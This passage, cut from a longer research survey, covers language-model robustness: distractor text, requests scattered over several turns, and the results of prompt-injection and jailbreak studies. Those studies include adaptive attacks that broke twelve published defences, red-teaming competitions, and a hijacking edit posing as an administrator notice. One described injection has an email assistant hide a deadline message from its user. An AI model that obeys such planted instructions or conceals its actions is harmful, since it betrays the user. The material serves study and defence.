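|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

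Look-alike text lowered the scores of six of the models by between 30% and 44%, and the weakest model's by 81%. These scores are harmonic means, which a single very low result can reduce sharply. The weakest model's 6.3 is largely due to one tool-use test on which it scored 0.8. With ordinary averages, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.2 to 57.0, a loss of 29%. These losses are still large, but the headline figure of 80% comes from one small model and depends on using the harmonic mean.

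Losses also depended on the task. With look-alike text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents. This may be because a model that has to find the answer in documents can use a misleading document instead of the right one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that even random text can undo a model's alignment training. Their stronger evidence is a test of answers about self-preservation, on which a random document lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5. They instead cite the social bias test, using scores that their results table lists under look-alike text. With that text, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0.

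To see what makes a distractor harmful, Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by how similar the two texts were. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the increase seems to come from models treating similar text as useful. The comparison doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning often makes performance worse when distractors are present. The five groups contain different pairs, and a distractor that confuses a model may both lengthen its reasoning and lead to mistakes, without the longer reasoning causing those mistakes.

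Distractors do much less harm when they are easy to tell apart from the useful material. Islam and colleagues gave sixteen open-weight models a chain of four rules (if X₀ then X₁, and so on), mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated things. Only some models got worse, and only with many extra rules. The extra rules had the same form as the useful ones but were meant to share no names with them, so a model could find the chain by matching names.

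### One request spread over several turns

People often start with a vague request and add the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated this with 15 models and 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving mathematics problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and another language model played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. For comparison, they also gave each model the original instruction in one message and, separately, all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list. They ran each model on each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

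In one of the problems, Jay is making snowballs, and the user reveals the details in five pieces:

1. The user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the answer appears to be 60/20 = 3 hours. The fifth piece changes this because eight snowballs melt per hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours. A model should get this right easily if it restarts the calculation. But if it tries to adjust its earlier answer, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours, which leaves out the snowballs that melt during those 1.2 hours.

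Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces, and scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those on the full instruction. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. Scores fell even though the scoring rule favoured the scattered version, in which the model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as it answered correctly. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the request over just two turns was enough to lower scores.

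Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts, using the scores from ten runs of the same instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of these scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude dropped by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a typical scattered instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart.

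The split is partly arithmetic, because four of the six tasks score answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 95% to 60%. In ten runs it will almost always succeed at least twice and fail at least twice, so its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises to 100. A small loss of aptitude therefore means that the model can still sometimes find the answer, not that it is nearly as good as before.

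Randomness in how models pick words does not fully explain the unreliability. When Laban and colleagues reduced that randomness as far as possible, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions but stayed at around 30 on scattered ones.

### Why models lose their way

Laban and colleagues noticed that models often filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. One of their experiments suggests that the earlier conversation harms performance. The simulated user ended by repeating every piece in a single message, so that message contained everything the model needed. GPT-4o scored 76.6 across four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received the same pieces as a list with no earlier conversation.

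The model's own earlier replies may cause part of the loss. When *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) repeated the mathematics conversations without the model's past replies, performance partly recovered. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using all six tasks and five models. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scattering the request had lowered scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, depending on the model, so removing the replies recovered only a small part of the loss.

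That average combines large effects in opposite directions. Without its earlier replies, a model did much better at calling software functions (+0.223) and worse at writing code (−0.133), perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. On the tasks with right and wrong answers, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed anyway if the model had tried again. To check this, Li and colleagues reran 40 conversations from one model with the replies left intact, and the versions without them still scored much higher. They had chosen those 40 from a small set, though, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other conversations.

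*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues instead that models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants. Having a second model rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction reduced the loss in performance significantly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which users withdraw or replace some of their requirements partway through. Telling the model exactly what the user finally wanted helped, but the model still did worse than when it got the final request in a single turn. At least in this harder case, then, misjudging the request explains some of the loss, and something else in the conversation explains the rest.

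### Newer models

Newer models still do worse when instructions are scattered, but the loss is smaller. In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the tests on GPT-5 and later models, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score on full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on full instructions is a poor predictor of how much it loses when they are scattered.

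Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, the latest from September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained. One of these was the finding that models overlook facts in the middle of a long context. They classed the finding that models have trouble with instructions spread over several turns as weakened, meaning newer models still have this trouble, but less of it.

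Language models can also break working code during long programming conversations. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight turns of changing requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. These percentages are not comparable with Laban and colleagues' because the task here grows from turn to turn.

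### The same meaning in a different form

A model can also give too much weight to the form of a question. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, written by Zewe for MIT News, describes a study of this problem by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT and other institutions. Training text on a given topic tends to use certain sentence patterns, and a model can learn to answer based on those patterns. For example, a model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical structure but makes no sense.

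The researchers built training data in which each topic had only one sentence pattern. They then changed the words while keeping the pattern, and the models often still gave the original answer, even to nonsense. When the researchers kept the meaning and changed the pattern, the models often failed. They found the same habit in existing models such as GPT-4 and Llama. The second result is the more convincing one. "Paris" is still there in the nonsense question, and a person who wanted to be helpful might guess "France" too. But a rephrased question has the same answer as before, so getting it wrong is clearly an error. (An attacker can use the same habit to get around a model's refusals.)

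In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, formed from random letters, in front of unchanged questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but some individual questions became much harder and others much easier.

Suppose a test has ten questions. With the added words, a model's chance of success drops from 90% to 40% on one question, rises from 40% to 90% on another and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy doesn't change, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang use two other measures. Instability is the average absolute change in the chance of success across all questions, which is 10 points here. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions with the largest drops, which is 50 points.

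They estimated each chance of success from 20 runs without the added words and 20 with them, using ten different sets of made-up words for the latter. With so few runs, luck alone would make the results on some questions look worse. They estimated the effect of luck by comparing runs without added words with each other, and subtracted it from both measures. The table shows results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam.

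| Model | Accuracy without added words | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The clearest case is GPT-4.1, whose average accuracy didn't change but whose chance of success fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. The affected questions differed almost entirely between models, so nobody could predict them from the test alone. Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect, and random web pages and earlier questions and answers also caused instability.

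These models ran without written reasoning. Telling GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. More reasoning effort also helped GPT-5.4 a lot at first, though going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further. This is more direct evidence about reasoning than Lee and colleagues' comparison, because the questions stay the same and only the effort changes. It suggests the opposite conclusion, that reasoning helps, at least when nobody could mistake the added text for a clue. Reasoning may still make results worse when the distractor looks useful.

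The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A random document lowered its score by 2.9 points in Lee and colleagues' study, and made-up words lowered it by 2.1 points in the other study, although the reasoning settings and scoring differed. The large average losses in Lee and colleagues' study come mostly from look-alike text and other tasks.

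### Ambiguous and artificial tests

A critic could say that some of these tests are unfair, because it is reasonable to assume that a document given with a question is relevant. The added text could also change the right answer.

Lee and colleagues gave a language model the question and the correct answer and had it check each look-alike distractor. They discarded a distractor if it altered the question or revealed the answer, which removed 2.7% of the items. The check is sensible, but it relies on the same kind of system that the distractors are meant to confuse. Made-up words avoid this problem because they contain no information that could change an answer. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also had three models flag ambiguous questions, and found that ambiguity was unrelated to how much the results changed.

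The objection does hold for one of Islam and colleagues' results. In another part of their test, the rules contradict each other and the expected answer is "Indeterminate". Models without reasoning training scored close to zero on this part. But the instructions did not specify that label for contradictions, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" is defensible. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how the models understood the label.

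The bulleted lists check whether splitting a request into pieces loses information. Models given all the pieces at once kept 95.1% of their ordinary performance, so little was lost. Laban and colleagues also read several hundred conversations and found mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software in fewer than 5% of them, and mistakes that put the tested model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%.

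Laban and colleagues think conversations with real people go worse than those with the simulated user, because real people digress and may never supply all the details. Real conversations could also go better, because a person who sees the answer "3 hours" can object that it ignores the melting, whereas the simulated user just supplies the next piece.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used conversations built from real patients' questions. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-ups, and the other models' scores fell too. This shows that the drop isn't confined to simulated users, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because a follow-up is a different question and may be harder. Laban and colleagues could compare the same problem given in one message and spread over several turns.

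## Deliberate attacks on language models in laboratories and public competitions

The first deliberate attacks on text targeted classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Researchers replaced a few words with near-synonyms, which kept the meaning for a human reader but changed the classifier's answer. Chat models gave attackers a new target because developers train them to refuse harmful requests. An attack that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak. In 2023, researchers automated jailbreaks with a program that leaves the request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a string of tokens added after the request, that makes the model comply. The search is slow. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that one standard version takes 500 steps, with 512 queries each, to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Also in 2023, Greshake and colleagues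 described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker changes only the outside material that the model reads, and the person harmed is usually the user.

Simple algorithms that need little computation break image classifiers' defences more reliably than any person can. Text has been harder to attack this way because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny degrees, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot in a direction that is hard to predict. Because good automated attacks were scarce and needed a lot of computation, many researchers tested their defences on lists of attacks that had worked against older models, or ran a general-purpose attack with little computation.

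### Why fixed tests mislead

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences with attacks that they adapted to each one.

Three of the defences add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a passage optimised against known jailbreaks. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that check the input or output and block whatever looks like an attack.

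The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to do so. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent repeats any of its tool calls, MELON flags the outside material as containing an instruction.

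Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a common test set for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The table shows the share of test cases in which an adaptive attack succeeded.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Added wording | Spotlighting | over 95% |
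| Added wording | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Added wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The figure for MELON applies to an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The automated search still succeeded in 76% of cases without that knowledge.

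More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a subset of cases that both the people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

A fixed test shows whether a defence stops the attacks in the test. Developers often build the defence around the same or similar attacks, so a good score is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. KataGo's developer had this problem with his hand-made ring positions. Nasr and colleagues saw no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the three wording defences and without them. Training on attacks has made image classifiers robust, but only when the training kept searching for new attacks against the current model, and only against the type of attack it searched for.

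Many of the successful injections are also hard to filter because they read like ordinary notes about office procedure. A filter that checks such a note out of context has no good basis for blocking it, and blocking notes like it would also block a lot of legitimate email.

These percentages do not predict how often real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues used a lot of computing power, and when attacking filters they had access to the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider might not. They also chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence and used different test sets, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is the best of the twelve. They argue that a defence was never secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day, since plenty of attackers can rent one. This is reasonable for a bank but less so for a service whose attackers are mostly opportunists,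 and Nasr and colleagues grant that filters are worth having against opportunists.

They conclude that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it sound. The harder the attacker tried, the stronger the evidence from a failed attack. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence spend time trying to break it by hand, using their knowledge of how it works, and make it easy for others to try. They also checked every successful attack themselves, because the same sort of input that fools the models under test can fool the models that researchers use as automatic judges.

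### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition to attack AI agents, held in spring 2025 on a website of the security company Gray Swan AI. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the agent was an assistant with access to medical records, and the participant had to get it to open another patient's file. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI judges assessed the results, and human experts heard appeals.

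Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of rule-breaking the organisers defined. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden statements or leaks, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. This gap is what one would expect if models have trouble telling data from instructions, but participants chose their own route in each setting, so the two groups of attacks may also differ in other ways.

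Across the competition, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of sessions but only about 3.4% of attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million), presumably because one session could contain several attempts.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

CAISI also described the second competition, in which participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts for a share of $40,000. All the attacks were indirect. The agent used tools such as an email account or a shop's order system in 18 of the 41 settings, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen and mouse in 8.

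An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent carry out a particular harmful action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A successful attack, hidden in a marketing email, makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

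Of the attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results cover 37 settings, after the organisers left out four from a trial round. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.8%), followed by operating a computer (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Some models departed from this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, failed on 16.2% of attempts when operating a computer, nearly twice its rate for tool use.

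The concealment rule lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed 23.7% of its harmful actions, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Someone who has lost money will care more about the 2% than the 0.5%, even if the agent disclosed the transfer.

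Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to see how well they transfer. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with a few words changed each time, worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models. Participants could adjust an attack from one model and try it on the next, which may make transfer look easier than it is. Still, the results suggest that models from competing companies share some weaknesses, and that attacks that are hard to find tend to work on many models.

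### What the competition rates leave out

Dziemian and colleagues made the attacker's job easier in some respects than it would be for a criminal emailing a stranger. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and which tools the agent had used so far. They also knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters that normally run alongside the model.

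In other respects, the attackers' job was harder. Each attack had a single turn, so an attacker couldn't respond to what the agent did and try to persuade it. Most of the models ran without written reasoning, which might have made them easier or harder to attack.

Participants moved between models and settings as they liked, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. However, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. The rough order of the models is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The researchers also ran each attempt only once. When they repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time, although at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT models.

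Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks. This seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could succeed more often. OpenAI, for example, has trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks, and reports that its own earlier models are highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections.

### Capability and robustness

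Dziemian and colleagues compared the attack success rates of 13 models with their scores on the GPQA Diamond science questions. More capable models failed slightly less often (correlation −0.31, p = 0.3). A correlation of that size would account for about a tenth of the variation between models. But with only 13 models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the data are consistent with either no link between capability and resistance to attack or a fairly substantial one.

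Models of similar ability can differ considerably in robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Zou and colleagues found the same with OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini in the 2025 competition. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly harder to attack.

Within one company's range, the stronger model sometimes resists attacks better. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for the small Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models showed the opposite pattern. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, the most capable of the three, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna.

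More reasoning does not reliably help either, although it made GPT-4.1 much steadier when researchers put made-up words in front of a question. Zou and colleagues saw a marginal gain when they turned on reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and almost none when they gave o3-mini more time. In the later competition's reruns, attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. An injection, unlike made-up words, gives the model a reason to comply, and the model can reason from it to the wrong conclusion. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than the model's capability. That fits the evidence, but developers publish too little about those methods for outsiders to check.

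### What repetition adds

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an attacker can usually try again. For the most and least robust models in the second competition, the formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives these chances of at least one success:

- 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39% for Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts
- 1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro after ten attempts

An attacker would need 139 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding against the first model and 8 against the second. The more robust model delays the attacker, which helps if the defender notices failed attempts and can block whoever makes them. The delay helps less when an attacker can send the same email to 10,000 people.

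Real attempts are not independent, partly because some settings are much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 for each of the 37 settings. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their effort evenly, about 30 settings would have had at least one successful attack, but only 13 did. Uneven effort may explain some of the shortfall, but the shortfall also suggests that successes cluster in the settings where the model is weak.

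Variation of this kind lowers the average chance of at least one success over repeated attempts. Suppose a model fails 8.5% of the time overall because it fails 17% of the time in half of the settings and never in the other half. After ten attempts in each setting, an attacker succeeds at least once in about 84% of the weak settings and none of the strong ones. The average is 42%, compared with 59% if the model failed 8.5% of the time in every setting. More attempts can't raise the average above 50%.

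Attackers' learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who has failed nine times may know what to change for the tenth, and one who has found a working attack can reuse it. In the second competition, successes against several models began to accumulate faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective strategy that others then used. Over the whole competition, however, successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

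Zou and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by trying 4,700 attacks selected from the 2025 competition on 19 models. With one query per setting, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of the settings, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in nearly all of the settings for most models. This is about what the formula for independent attempts predicts: after ten attempts, 89% for a model that starts at 20% and almost 100% for one that starts at 60%. But these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the result applies to an attacker with a stock of proven attacks. Someone starting without one would need more attempts. The attacks also worked on the two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini.

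Claude Opus 4.6 resisted repeated attacks much better than the formula for independent attempts would suggest. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card that Anthropic published in February 2026, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% by the eighth and been almost certain to succeed long before the 200th, so apparently about a fifth of the cases resisted every attack tried. The model's safety also depended heavily on its task, since none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment.

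### Rates in developers' own reports

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish how often injection attacks succeed against their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In the company's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks from GPT-Red, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions. The other test used 1,810 attacks collected in Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

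Astra is clearly an improvement on Sol, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. The attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's own test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, and by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Some of the discrepancy arises because the two measures count different things. Another likely reason is that OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so its test resembles the training. Nasr and colleagues recommend this kind of training, with an attacker that keeps adapting, but in Tseng and colleagues' Go experiments, a network trained this way was still vulnerable to a new adversary when it searched little. Gray Swan's attacks are therefore the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers, because people and programs outside OpenAI contributed to them.

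The smaller models in the same generation are less robust. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injection attacks, and GPT-6 Luna, which free users get, resisted 95.80%. These results come from OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), as reported by Bao Yilong for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Claude Fable 5 is the version of that model for general use. Citing the same system card, the technology blog Digital Applied (2026) gives attack success rates on coding tasks of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, against an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. The blog's summary does not make clear whether these rates are per attempt or per scenario, and the two could differ greatly with that many attempts.

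When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks on two generations of Google's models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because participants had developed some of the attacks on it, while Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition.

All of these companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its latest in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

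| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Each attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding tasks, adaptive attacker | Unclear | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | First attempt | 17.8% |
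| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2,679 attacks from the second competition | Each attempt | 16% |

This table can't reliably rank the models, because the tests differ in who wrote the attacks, how many attempts they allowed, what the agent was doing, whether safeguards were on and what counted as success. Any one of these can change the rate more than the choice of model does. For Claude Opus 4.6, going from one attempt to 200 raised the rate by a factor of four, and going from a coding environment to a graphical interface raised it from zero to 78.6%. OpenAI looks far ahead if Astra's 0.21% is compared with the 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but far behind Anthropic if Astra's 8.5% is compared with the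 0.41% for Claude Fable 5.

Comparisons within a single test, such as Astra against Sol, are much more reliable, but a test made up of old attacks tends to make new models look more robust than they are. Gray Swan gives each company the successful attacks on its own models so that the company can strengthen the next ones, and a model that has learned to resist last spring's attacks will score well on a test that reuses them.

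## Experiments on hybrid systems that combine transformers with reinforcement learning

Developers add RL to transformers for purposes such as making them reason at length before they answer or making their stated probabilities match how often they are right. It is hard to tell from finished products whether RL also changes how easily they fail, because two products usually differ in size, training data and much else. The RL-trained transformer Go player lost to cyclic attacks, but there was no version without RL to compare it with. A cleaner comparison uses a matched pair, meaning two versions of the same model, one of which has had an extra stage of training.

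### Models that return decisions

Hu and colleagues included two such pairs in JevAdvBench, their benchmark for typed decision models. Given a question about some material, these models, which include Jev, return the probability that a statement is true, one option from a list, or a level on a scale. For options and levels, they also return a confidence between 0 and 1. The company TypeSafe used RL to calibrate Jev's decisions, so answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

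A yes-or-no decision is correct if the probability falls on the right side of 50%, and a choice is correct if the most probable option is the right one. On a scale, the model's answer is the expected level, Σ k·p(k), and it is correct if it is within half a level of the reference answer. Suppose a content moderation question has levels from 0 to 3, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. The expected level is 1.7, which is correct if the reference answer is 2.

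The benchmark has 862 questions. To attack one, a second language model proposes up to 24 edits, submits them to Jev and sees how far each one moved the decision away from the reference answer. It uses these results to propose the next batch, and it stops when the decision is clearly wrong or the query budget runs out. Most of the twelve attack methods work this way, and they fall into four families:

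- Linguistic edits change characters or words, or rephrase a sentence.
- Contextual edits add background, somebody's opinion or a flawed argument for a wrong answer.
- Hijacking edits add a command, for instance in a notice that pretends to come from an administrator.
- Structural edits reorder the options or the evidence, or add wrong options that are almost right.

A language model voted three times on whether the reference answer was still correct after each edit. Edits that reordered options or evidence did not need this check. Edits that had fooled any of the tested models got a stricter review, which could remove an edit only if a model from another company agreed. Of the 7,802 edits, 5,586 were kept.

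This check is less reliable than its several stages suggest. When Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 52 of the edits case by case, the first review agreed with its labels 75% of the time and the stricter review 74%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.14 for the first review and 0.41 for the stricter one. If every removed edit counts as a failed attack, the overall success rate falls from 46.3% to 32.3%, but this lower rate still doesn't correct for invalid edits that the check missed.

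Jev can also give different answers to identical requests, so Hu and colleagues sent the unchanged questions again. Of the 2,388 answers, 4 (0.17%) were wrong. They counted an attack as successful only if at least two of three attacked answers were wrong, so chance explains almost none of the successes.

Jev itself supplied 586 of the 862 reference answers, on questions that it answered consistently over ten runs. Three other language models, answering independently, agreed with nearly all of these answers, so they are probably right. But using them inflates Jev's accuracy without an attack, which was 92.9%. Almost all of its errors must be in the other 276 questions, which implies an accuracy of roughly 78% there. The attack success rates are less affected, because they count only questions that Jev got right.

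### Arguments work almost as well as commands

Jev's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8%, but this understates the damage because the lower figure leaves out questions that Jev got wrong to begin with. When both figures cover the same questions, the fall is from 99.3% to 53.9%.

The table shows the share of correct decisions that each method overturned. The last four columns show the matched pairs, which received the edits the search had found on Jev.

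| Edit | Jev | Decider-2b | Decider-2b with more RL | StartLux | StartLux with reasoning and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters | 24.1% | 8.9% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
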